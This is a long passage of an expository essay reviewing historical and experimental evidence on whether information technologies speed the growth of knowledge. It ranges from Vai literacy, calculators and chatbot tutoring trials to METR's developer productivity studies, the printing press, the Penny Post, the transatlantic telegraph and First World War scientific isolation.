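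Another test drew on the difficulty of reading the script, which has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, even though tone changes the meaning of Vai words. Readers say a string of syllables aloud, trying different tones and vowel lengths, until they recognize the words. The researchers played recordings of sentences spoken with pauses between syllables, and asked listeners to repeat each sentence and answer a question about it. Advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years. When the pauses came between whole words instead, readers had no advantage.

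The Vai results are good evidence against the idea that learning to read makes people more logical in general. A Wilson Quarterly summary of the 1981 book reports the same pattern, in which only Vai from Western-style schools did better on "logical functions". Scribner and Cole attribute the schooled group's advantage to practice, since pupils spend years treating each problem as an example of a general type.

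Vai men weren't randomly assigned to learn the script, however, so those who learned it may already have been better at explaining things. Most also used writing for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected skills to spread more widely where people used it for many. Only a few Vai scholars wrote histories of their families and clans, so people did little of the comparing and correcting that Goody and Watt described in Greece. Goody and Watt's argument about how literacy changes a society over centuries is largely unaffected by the study, because it doesn't depend on individual readers becoming more logical.

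### Pencils, calculators and search engines

Scribner and Cole looked for lasting effects of writing on the mind, while Engelbart tested how much the ease of writing matters while someone is doing it. He tied a pencil to a brick, because it was simpler to make a tool worse than to invent a better one. A short passage that took 20 seconds to write with an ordinary pencil took 42 with the brick, even in large, hurried writing. Writing it twice with the brick tired the hand and arm.

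Engelbart asked what civilisation would have been like if every pencil had been as awkward as the one attached to a brick. He thought people would have done fewer calculations, written out fewer careful arguments and developed different ideas as a result. The brick test was a demonstration, not a controlled study, and it supports only the claim that a clumsy tool slows writing down. Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support for the wider effects on civilisation.

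Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that calculators generally don't harm pupils' skills, although many teachers feared that pupils who relied on them would never learn to do arithmetic without them. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons generally became better at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was the fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. In 2003 Aimee Ellington found that pupils did better when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators the results were mixed, but she found no harm to pupils' skills.

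These results may not apply to chatbots. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to multiply, but a chatbot can do that too.

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested something close to Plato's complaint in a 2011 paper on what they called Google effects on memory. In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who believed it would erase their entries remembered more than those who believed it would save them. In another, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

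Attempts to replicate the paper's findings have had mixed results. A team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated the colour-naming experiment and reported in 2018 that they had not found the effect. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only when they had reason to trust the saving process. This finding is much narrower than the claim that the internet weakens memory. People seem to put less effort into remembering what they expect to be able to look up, which may be sensible.

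### Learning with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same underlying model with instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group had neither.

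GPT Base raised grades during practice by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. After the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had access, apparently because they had used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this loss, but its users kept little of their gain from practice. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that pupils with AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

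Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only about ten minutes. They gave 354 Americans 15 problems with fractions. For the first 12, one group had a chatbot preloaded with the correct solutions, so they could get each one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning. This group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout.

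Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design, as Liu and colleagues pointed out. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the chatbot, so that group may have kept more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, with 667 recruits, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the other group 77. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

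How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the people without AI, and those who ignored the chatbot solved 89 per cent. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain these results, though the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The people who asked for answers probably did worse because they missed the practice that the others got, and because some of them lost patience. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour.

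Not every trial has found harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by the number of discs each player held. Players did better while they had AI help. Without it, they held 0.25 more discs per game than players who had never had help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who did best with AI tended to do worse alone, and the assisted players rated their unassisted success more highly than the never-assisted players did.

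Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that ChatGPT's hints helped people learn. They gave 274 people algebra and statistics problems with either hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with no help, although the difference between the two hint groups was not significant. The hints were prepared in advance, and the learners had no chatbot to do the problems for them.

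Evidence over longer periods is weaker because researchers can't easily assign pupils to spend years with or without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a 2026 paper on how to test people after AI help, cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform. It compares problems that are easier and harder to solve with AI, with and without supervision, and attributes a loss of study time and knowledge to AI. Neither study is an experiment, but their results agree with those of the classroom trial.

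### Programmers with an AI assistant

Unlike pupils, who do exercises to learn, programmers mainly need their programs to work. Early trials with programmers found large gains from AI. In one, people using it wrote a very basic web server 56 per cent faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, doubted that such tasks resembled real work. They recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

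Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. This order stopped developers from redefining a task to suit the tool. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

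Tasks took developers 19 per cent longer when the researchers allowed AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. The developers' forecasts of which tasks would take longest were reasonably good, so their misjudgement was specific to AI's effect on their speed. This is a reason to be careful with AI companies' figures on their own output.

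Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found signs that AI helped least where developers knew the code best, and that it performed poorly on such large projects. They warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

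METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18 per cent, though the confidence interval runs from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4 per cent reduction, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase.

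METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it.

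Withholding such tasks can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI then cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the researchers will find that AI saves nothing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this, and estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent using assumptions chosen to favour AI. METR thinks it likely that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but can't tell from its data by how much.

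### From one person's work to the pace of science

Someone who will always have the tool may not care how well they would do without it, just as few people mind that they can't extract a square root by hand. The loss of skill becomes serious when the tool makes a mistake and its user has to notice. Ashby thought that the skill in solving problems lies in rejecting wrong answers, and a person who has never practised may be poor at that. Liu and colleagues' chatbot always had the right answer, so their trials didn't measure how many people would have caught a wrong one.

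Performance with the tool is closer to what matters for science, but these trials cover only part of a scientist's work. Someone else chose the fraction problems, and METR's developers defined each task before starting it. A scientist also has to decide what is worth doing, and wait for experiments. If programming takes up half the time in a research project, a tool that cuts programming time by 18 per cent shortens the project by 9 per cent.

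A trial with a few dozen people also hardly changes everyone else's work. Other developers usually reviewed the code that METR's participants wrote, and 16 people could not have added much to the reviewers' load. If every developer used AI to submit more code, reviewers would have more to read. That might slow down people with and without AI alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the slowdown.

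The loop claim depends on how the gains change from one generation of tools to the next, and a single trial measures only one generation. METR's two trials come closest to a series. On METR's central estimates, AI went from adding 19 per cent to the original developers' time to saving 18 per cent within about a year. If those figures were sound, they would show that the tools were improving quickly, which corresponds to the exponent a in the growth equation. They would not measure b, the rate at which the remaining problems get harder. Estimating either one for a whole field requires historical records rather than experiments.

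## Evidence from printing: city growth and the content of English books

Printing has the longest record of any machine for handling information, and historians disagree about what it did for knowledge. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that it made texts stable, so that people could compare them and build on them. Scribes added mistakes whenever they copied a book, so a text tended to get worse with age. A printer made hundreds of nearly identical copies, so readers in different cities could look at the same page, report errors and find them corrected in the next edition. One of her examples was the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who as a young man could compare printed tables based on Ptolemy with others based on Copernicus, and check both against the sky.

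Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was much less reliable than this. Printers pirated one another's books and changed them without asking the author, and copies of a single edition could differ. A careful reader wanted to know who had printed a book before believing it. Tycho had his own press and paper mill on his island, which gave him some control over how his work appeared. In Johns's account, the book trade and the scientific societies took a long time to make print trustworthy.

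The two accounts suggest different dates for the start of any feedback loop. If printing itself made texts stable, knowledge should have begun to build on itself soon after the first presses. If stable texts depended on trust, this could have begun much later.

### Cities with and without a press

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had opened shops in 205 European cities, about one in nine of the total, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Economists have looked for an effect on national productivity or income and found none. The usual explanation is that books were too small a part of the economy for even a large fall in their price to matter.

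Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them. He controlled for population, ports, navigable rivers, universities, capital status and the security of property.

The size of the effect depends on the method. An ordinary regression on 495 cities implies that an early press left a city about 21 per cent larger in 1600 than it would otherwise have been. The cities that got presses had not grown significantly faster than the others between 1400 and 1500, which is some evidence that printers weren't simply choosing towns that were already growing faster.

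Printers might still have chosen towns for promising features that historians can't see, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects which cities get a press but doesn't affect their growth in any other way. Distance mattered because casting metal type, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, was a trade secret. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the process from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. They travelled outwards from Mainz looking for a backer and enough customers, and those who found both had little reason to move on.

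In Dittmar's data, a city 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was about 6 percentage points less likely to have an early press and grew about 3 per cent less in the sixteenth century. If distance affected growth only through presses, six extra presses per hundred cities added 3 per cent to average growth. Dividing 0.03 by 0.06 gives 0.5 as the effect of one press on a logarithmic scale. Dittmar's estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.58, which corresponds to a city 78 per cent larger than it would have been without a press.

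This is about three times the ordinary estimate, but it is much less precise. Dittmar's standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's population. The method would also fail if being near Mainz helped cities after 1500 for some reason other than printing. Dittmar found no significant link between distance from Mainz and a city's earlier growth, its size in 1500 or whether it had a university. He also repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. But those estimates range from −14 to 2, probably because distance from these cities poorly predicts which places had presses, and a test this imprecise could easily miss a problem.

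### What city growth can reveal about knowledge

Dittmar studied population because income figures are unavailable for most of these cities. Deaths outnumbered births in towns at the time, so a city could grow only if people moved there, and they moved for wages, opportunities and a livelier culture. Growth is therefore reasonable evidence that a city was prospering, but only indirect evidence about knowledge, because a city can prosper by using old ideas more widely.

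That may be most of what happened. Among ports, having an early press was associated with a roughly fourfold difference in size by 1600, although this estimate is based on only 16 ports with presses and 29 without. Away from the coast, the estimated effect was small and could have been due to chance. Dittmar argues that ports gained most from books for merchants. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the earliest known printed mathematics book, was for young men going into trade. Other books for merchants taught bookkeeping or contained tables that saved them from working out interest and tariffs. Hundreds of these books were published between 1480 and 1550.

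A merchant with a printed table could do calculations that he might have got wrong in his head, so the books amplified intelligence in the individual sense, but they didn't necessarily help anyone invent anything. Dittmar thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which mostly travelled with skilled workers. Printing itself is an example, since the earliest known published instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, about 90 years after Gutenberg's invention.

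The comparison between cities also doesn't measure what Europe gained as a whole. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that presses in some cities didn't slow the growth of others. If some migrants would otherwise have gone to a town without a press, part of this growth only moved from one place to another. The benefits were local partly because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Carrying them about 360 kilometres between Lyons and Poitiers added 20 per cent to the price.

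Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* (2019) found that cities whose printers produced more business education books grew more, while Protestant books were associated with changes in city institutions. Competition among printers helped to predict what they published. But a prosperous city might have both more printers and more demand for business books, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to separate cause from effect. Dittmar's earlier *New media, competition and growth* (2015), which followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities, found that when an owner died early, his firm's output fell sharply, but new printers moved in. Competition and total output in the city then rose and stayed higher.

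If competition leads printers to publish more useful books, a press's effect on knowledge depends partly on how much competition its owner faces, and two cities with the same machine could get different results. Some printed material may have held growth back. Presses helped to spread the Reformation, and religion was a major cause of the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, during which the output of German presses fell by roughly 80 per cent. Dittmar suggests that religious conflict may have cancelled some of the economic benefit of printing.

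The timing also fits poorly with the loop claim. Among the 202 cities with a population figure for every century, those with early presses had a large growth advantage between 1500 and 1600. In the next two centuries the estimated advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A loop within the printing cities should have widened their lead, though the comparison gets weaker as other towns acquire presses.

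Printing technology also changed little between 1500 and 1800. English book prices levelled off at about a third of what they had been before Gutenberg, and Dutch prices took three more centuries to halve again. In the growth equation, a single large fall in the cost of books raises the constant c but not the feedback exponent e. Printers supplied more books without getting much better tools in return, so any feedback loop had to run through what readers did with the books.

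### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks such a loop did eventually start. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he distinguished theoretical knowledge of how nature works from practical knowledge of how to do things, which he called "propositional" and "prescriptive" knowledge. They correspond roughly to science and technology but are broader. Theoretical knowledge includes a list of the places where a mineral occurs, for example, and practical knowledge includes a method of breeding cattle.

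Mokyr argued that for most of history inventions such as the mechanical clock came in short bursts and then stopped, because knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of techniques contributed little to each other. In the eighteenth century, during what he called the Industrial Enlightenment, people began to connect the two. Progress in each then made further work on the other more productive, so growth could sustain itself.

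Mathematicians such as Euler and Bernoulli, for example, tried to work out how water wheels should behave. Their early predictions were usually wrong, but gave engineers such as John Smeaton something definite to test. Smeaton found better designs by building and measuring models, and his measurements helped correct the theory. Traditional wheels captured about 30 to 40 per cent of the water's energy, and the improved ones captured 60 to 80 per cent.

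Theory could also mislead engineers. Those who believed that nature abhors a vacuum expected a suction pump to raise water to any height, but it fails above about ten metres. Instruments also led to mistakes in theory. Early telescopes made stars look like small discs, and astronomers who thought the discs were real concluded that the stars would have to be absurdly large if Copernicus was right.

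Historians can find plenty of examples on both sides, but it is hard to tell which were typical. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) is the first attempt to test Mokyr's argument with numbers.

### Measuring new ideas from title pages

Julius Koschnick, an economist at the University of Southern Denmark, began with 285,985 titles published between 1600 and 1800, taken from a catalogue of everything printed in England or in English. He added short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. English titles then averaged about 55 words and often filled the title page, so they are more like abstracts than like modern titles.

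Only a small part of this collection bears directly on Mokyr's argument. Koschnick counted applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias as theoretical. His practical group was technical books on trades and farming, works on navigation and scientific instruments, and patents. He left out medicine and biology. The two groups together contain about 9,000 books, not counting the patents, and each of his main calculations uses only about 3,000 titles.

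Few writers of the time cited their sources in a countable form, so Koschnick compared the meanings of texts. He used a language model trained mostly on texts from before 1800, and trained it further on these titles and patents. A model trained on modern text might not capture that a "fire engine" was a steam engine, or that chemists once took phlogiston seriously. His model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, and titles with similar meanings get similar lists.

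To calculate a title's innovation index, Koschnick took the 20 most similar titles that appeared in the same field during the next 20 years and averaged their similarity to it. He then divided this by the average for the 20 most similar earlier titles in the field. For example, a book on pumps that averaged 0.6 against later titles and 0.5 against earlier ones would have an index of 1.2, because the field became more like the book after it appeared.

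The spillover index measures how much a title drew on the other kind of knowledge. For the book on pumps, Koschnick would calculate how closely it resembled theoretical works from the previous 20 years, then divide that score by how closely the 20 recent practical works most like it resembled those same theoretical works. If the book scores 0.44 and the similar works score 0.40, the index is 1.1, which suggests that the book's author used theory more than others who wrote about similar things.

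These measures are indirect, and in the historical data they are weak. The innovation index has a correlation of 0.02 with later citations of patents from 1720 to 1799, and 0.07 with the number of editions a book went through. Koschnick notes that other measures of innovation don't agree well with each other either. In modern data, the correlation between a patent's citations and its market value is 0.11. His index has a higher correlation with citations for modern patents, at 0.25.

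His list of the most innovative works in physics is more reassuring, since it includes works by Boyle, Kepler, Descartes and Hooke. It also includes one by Alexander Ross, who wrote to criticize another man's natural philosophy. The index measures whether people went on discussing a subject, not who was right about it.

Koschnick then estimated two elasticities. The first is the percentage increase in a practical title's innovation index associated with a 1 per cent increase in spillovers from theory. The second is the same measure for theoretical titles and spillovers from practice. A feedback loop requires both to be positive. If only the first were positive, science would help engineers, but their advances would not lead to further advances in science.

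### The change around 1740

| Period | Theory to practice | Practice to theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | negative | about zero |
| 1720–1739 | turning positive | about zero |
| 1740–1759 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.146 | 0.114 |

Before 1720, practical titles that drew more on theory were less innovative than others in the same field and year. Many of these more theoretical titles relied on traditional medicine or farming lore, and some proposed schemes that would never have been profitable, such as melting metal with a burning glass. Both elasticities were positive from about 1740, close to when Mokyr said the loop began.

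An elasticity of 0.146 means that doubling the spillover index goes with about 10.6 per cent more innovation, since 2 to the power of 0.146 is 1.106. The corresponding increase in the other direction was 8.3 per cent in 1760–1779. But doubling the index is a big change. The spread of the index in Koschnick's data suggests that a title one standard deviation above average would be only about 4 or 5 per cent more innovative. Innovation here is a ratio between similarity scores, so this doesn't mean 4 or 5 per cent more discoveries.

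The results for patents are less consistent. Spillovers from theory made no clear difference until 1760–1779, when doubling them was associated with 9.4 per cent more innovation. The link was strong in engines, mining, metals and pottery, but Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles, the industry most people associate with the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that textile inventors may have relied more on tinkering. When he counted patents among the practical works that theorists could draw on, the estimate for 1760–1779 was no longer significant. He prefers to leave them out because patent specifications were expensive and hard to consult.

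The model's results could reflect a change in how people wrote. If all authors gradually adopted the same fashionable vocabulary, books on different subjects would look more alike even if nobody had learned anything. Koschnick tested this by replacing the theoretical or practical works with books from fields that should not matter, such as poetry, drama and prophecy. Spillovers from these fields did not rise similarly.

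Koschnick then tried each of the roughly 45 other subjects in the catalogue. For 1760–1779, none had an effect as large as the real one in either direction. If the real field were no different from the rest, it would rank first of 46 by chance about 2 per cent of the time. For 1740–1759, medicine had a larger effect on theoretical works than practical knowledge did. This doesn't weaken the result much, because medicine is partly theoretical knowledge and he had excluded it for convenience.

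In another test, he had the language model GPT-4o rewrite all the titles in a simpler style. The positive results after 1740 remained even though the model replaced more than half the words. Shuffling titles between years made the pattern disappear, as expected if the growing number of books wasn't causing it.

These tests make it unlikely that the result is only about style. They don't show that borrowing from the other kind of knowledge caused a book to be innovative, and Koschnick calls his estimates associations. A clever author with good connections might read widely and also write influential books, even if the reading made little difference. Some of his other results fit this explanation as well as his own. Between 1740 and 1779, practical works by fellows of the Royal Society scored 8.7 per cent higher for spillovers from theory, and those by members of the Society of Arts, which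 offered encouragement to useful inventions, scored 13.3 per cent higher. Koschnick thinks the societies helped people to find ideas outside their own field. This is plausible, but the societies also chose their members, and his main calculation compares titles within a field and year without adjusting for who wrote them.

### Nearly three centuries

If Koschnick's dates are right, a positive feedback loop between theory and practice began about 290 years after Gutenberg's press. The press alone was not enough to start it, and Goody came to think that writing, too, was not enough by itself.

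The delay is easier to explain on Johns's account than on Eisenstein's, at least for this kind of loop. Printed books could give an engineer access to theory, but the theory had to be good enough to use, and he had to know which parts to believe. Koschnick finds that spillovers from theory were associated with more innovation in practical works whose titles resembled the language of precise measurement. For spillovers into theory, Newtonian mechanics and the scientific method seemed to matter more. People had to develop all of these after printing arrived, probably with the help of books. Readers also began complaining that there were too many books to read long before 1740, so a shortage of books was not always the obstacle.

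The evidence still leaves a large gap, because Koschnick's main estimates cover only England and begin in 1640, when printing was already almost two centuries old. They would miss an earlier feedback loop that might have started and stopped in Venice or Antwerp. He also measures only how theory and practice affected each other, so his two elasticities would not show whether astronomers had been building on printed astronomy since the sixteenth century, as Eisenstein thought.

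### Why a positive loop can still fade

Mokyr called a feedback loop positive when growth in one kind of knowledge raises the marginal product of the other. This is a weaker condition than accelerating growth, as an example using Koschnick's numbers illustrates. Suppose that spillovers from theory double once, and that a 1 per cent rise in innovation always produces a 1 per cent rise in spillovers to the other side. The second assumption is only for illustration, because Koschnick doesn't measure how innovation affects spillovers. Practical innovation rises by 10.6 per cent, which raises theoretical innovation by about 1.2 per cent, which then raises practical innovation by less than 0.2 per cent. Each kind of knowledge helps the other, but the effect of the initial increase almost disappears after one round of feedback.

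Growth also depends on how much each kind of knowledge contributes to its own progress. Suppose the rate of discovery in theory is proportional to existing theory raised to the power a times existing practice raised to the power b, and the rate of discovery in practice follows the same rule with theory and practice swapped. If the two grow together, the feedback exponent is a + b. With the cross-effect b fixed at 0.15, an a of 0.35 gives an exponent of 0.5, and percentage growth slows as knowledge accumulates, while an a of 0.95 gives an exponent of 1.1, and percentage growth accelerates. Changing b from negative to positive favours growth by raising the exponent, but it doesn't determine whether the exponent reaches 1.

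Koschnick's method can't show how fast knowledge grew, because it compares each title with others from the same year, and any change that affects all of them equally doesn't appear in the results. Even if English authors had been producing fewer new ideas every decade, those who combined theory with practice would still have come out ahead of their contemporaries. Koschnick describes his coefficients as cross-effects rather than growth rates, and says they don't show how much knowledge people produced.

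The elasticities don't show a clear acceleration over time either. Between 1740–1759 and 1760–1779, one rose slightly and the other fell slightly. The number of theoretical and practical works began to grow faster around the middle of the century. But more authors could produce more books without any of them becoming more productive, and Koschnick doesn't measure output per author.

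## Evidence from cheaper letters, telegraphs and computer networks

Printing spread over decades to towns that printers chose, but the cost of communication has sometimes changed everywhere at once. On 10 January 1840 the British Post Office began charging one penny to send a letter of up to half an ounce anywhere in the United Kingdom. The price had previously risen with distance, so some towns got much larger cuts than others, and no town chose its own cut.

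Researchers can therefore compare the change in places where the price fell a lot with the change in places where it fell only a little. Suppose the price fell little between two neighbouring towns and a lot between two distant ones. Scientists in the neighbouring towns cite one another 10 times in the 1830s and 12 times in the 1840s, while those in the distant towns go from 10 citations to 15. If the neighbouring towns show how much citation was growing anyway, the distant pair would have reached 12 without the reform, and the other three citations are the estimated effect of cheaper letters. The towns don't have to be alike, but the method assumes that nothing else in the 1840s increased citation more between distant towns than between neighbouring ones.

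### The Penny Post

Before Britain's postal reform of 1840, a single sheet cost 4 pence to send 15 miles and 10 pence to send 150, and the recipient usually paid. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or between 10 and 20 per cent of a professor's daily wage. After the reform, the same letter cost 2 pence. The number of letters posted in Great Britain rose from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840, and reached 312 million by 1850. Most of the extra letters added to communication instead of replacing other forms of it, because people had few other ways to communicate over long distances. The telegraph lines that opened from 1844 at first carried mainly railway signals.

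Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, looked for an effect of cheaper postage on science in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, the leading British scientific journal. Authors at that time cited people rather than publications, usually by surname alone, so the researchers had to identify each person and find out where he lived. In 389 articles from 1830 to 1849, they traced 1,251 citations to living scientists in Great Britain. They then calculated the old postage between each pair of towns from a map of the post roads and a list of 618 post offices.

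In the 1830s, doubling the postage between two towns was associated with about 56 per cent fewer citations between them. In the 1840s, twice the old postage was associated with only about 22 per cent fewer. Hanlon and colleagues conclude that the reform removed around 70 per cent of this gap in citations, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that other effects of distance probably account for the rest. They adjusted for how many citations each town gave and received in each decade, so the general growth of science in one city can't explain the result.

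Railways might explain some of the effect. The first passenger line opened in 1830, and by 1849 trains had made it much easier for scientists in distant cities to meet. The main citation estimates do not separately adjust for travel between each pair of towns, although the patent estimates do adjust for travel costs.

Citations also measure only whether scientists used one another's work. The journal published 443 articles in the 20 years, too few to test whether towns with larger price cuts produced more science.

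There were more patents, 7,172 in England and Wales over the same period. Hanlon and colleagues estimated how many people each town's residents could reach by letter and how cheaply, and how much the reform improved this access. Towns where the improvement was one standard deviation larger produced more patents, with estimated coefficients of 0.075 and 0.114 in the two preferred versions of the calculation. The researchers describe this as an increase of 2.2 to 3.3 per cent. But they used a Poisson model, the usual choice for counts, in which coefficients of that size normally mean an increase of about 8 to 12 per cent, so they may have understated their result.

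The estimates are also imprecise. Both are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and other versions of the calculation gave coefficients as high as 0.44. Hanlon and colleagues left out London, which produced far more patents than anywhere else and probably depended less on the post, so their result is about invention in the provinces.

Letters from the time suggest how cheap post might have helped. John Henslow, the botanist who had taught Charles Darwin, organised farmers in Suffolk to run agricultural experiments together. In 1843 he told Rowland Hill, who had campaigned for the penny rate, that the scheme depended entirely on that rate. He had sent out 100 copies of his instructions, and the replies had led to a correspondence he could not otherwise have kept up.

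### The Atlantic telegraph and the price of cotton

Until engineers completed a working transatlantic telegraph cable on 28 July 1866, news travelled between Britain and the United States by steamship, which took 7 to 15 days. The cable cut this to one day. Engineers had failed for ten years to achieve this, so merchants could not reliably predict when, or whether, the cable would work.

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used the transatlantic telegraph cable to measure the value of fresh information to cotton merchants. A merchant who bought cotton in New York had to guess what it would sell for when it reached Liverpool, and before the cable his latest Liverpool prices were more than a week old. Steinwender collected daily prices, exports and news reports from newspapers for the year before the cable and the year after. After the cable, the gap between New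 York and Liverpool prices became smaller and steadier. Exports rose on average and varied more from day to day, because merchants could send more cotton when British mills wanted it.

The American Civil War had ended only a year earlier, so the cotton trade was changing for other reasons too. Steinwender therefore also used differences in steamship speed caused by the weather. In the months before the cable, faster crossings narrowed the price gap much as the telegraph did later. After July 1866, the gap widened again whenever the cable temporarily failed. The recovery from the war would not easily explain both patterns.

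Steinwender estimates that the cable was worth about 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports. This doesn't tell us much about science, where results can be useful for centuries and saving nine days usually matters far less than it does to a merchant who relies on current cotton prices. She mentions an argument by other economists that the telegraph also helped production techniques spread between countries, but she did not measure this. Scientists' work probably wouldn't suffer noticeably unless news took much longer than ten days to reach them, as it did for some during the First World War.

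### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War split most of the world's leading scientists into two camps in 1914. Britain and France, later joined by the United States, were on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary were on the other. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the isolation from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists also met less often, holding 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

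Using papers from 160 leading journals, Iaria and colleagues found that the share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to references to work from scientists' home countries. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as much as before, which suggests that they mostly didn't know about the new ones, rather than refusing to cite them out of hostility. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two camps' research topics also became less similar.

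To test whether this hurt research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign work with those who had relied on the best work from their own country. American biochemists had depended heavily on research from the other camp, and American biologists on research done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who were cut off also did less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents ("magnetron", for example, appeared 9,638 times). Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side lost less, and that loss could have been due to chance.

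The war also disrupted science in other ways, especially for chemists, whom governments recruited to develop poison gas. But the results held when Iaria and colleagues left chemists out. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were not dying at a higher rate than others. The results changed little when they counted only papers in journals from the scientists' own camp, so losing places to publish can't be the whole explanation. Iaria and colleagues still can't separate the effect of missing journals from that of missing conferences, visits and letters, since these stopped at about the same time.

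The most useful part of the missing literature was very small. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research, ranked by later citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. Iaria and colleagues think the main obstacle to access is now finding this small part, because anyone can obtain a paper quickly but must first pick it out from the millions published every year.

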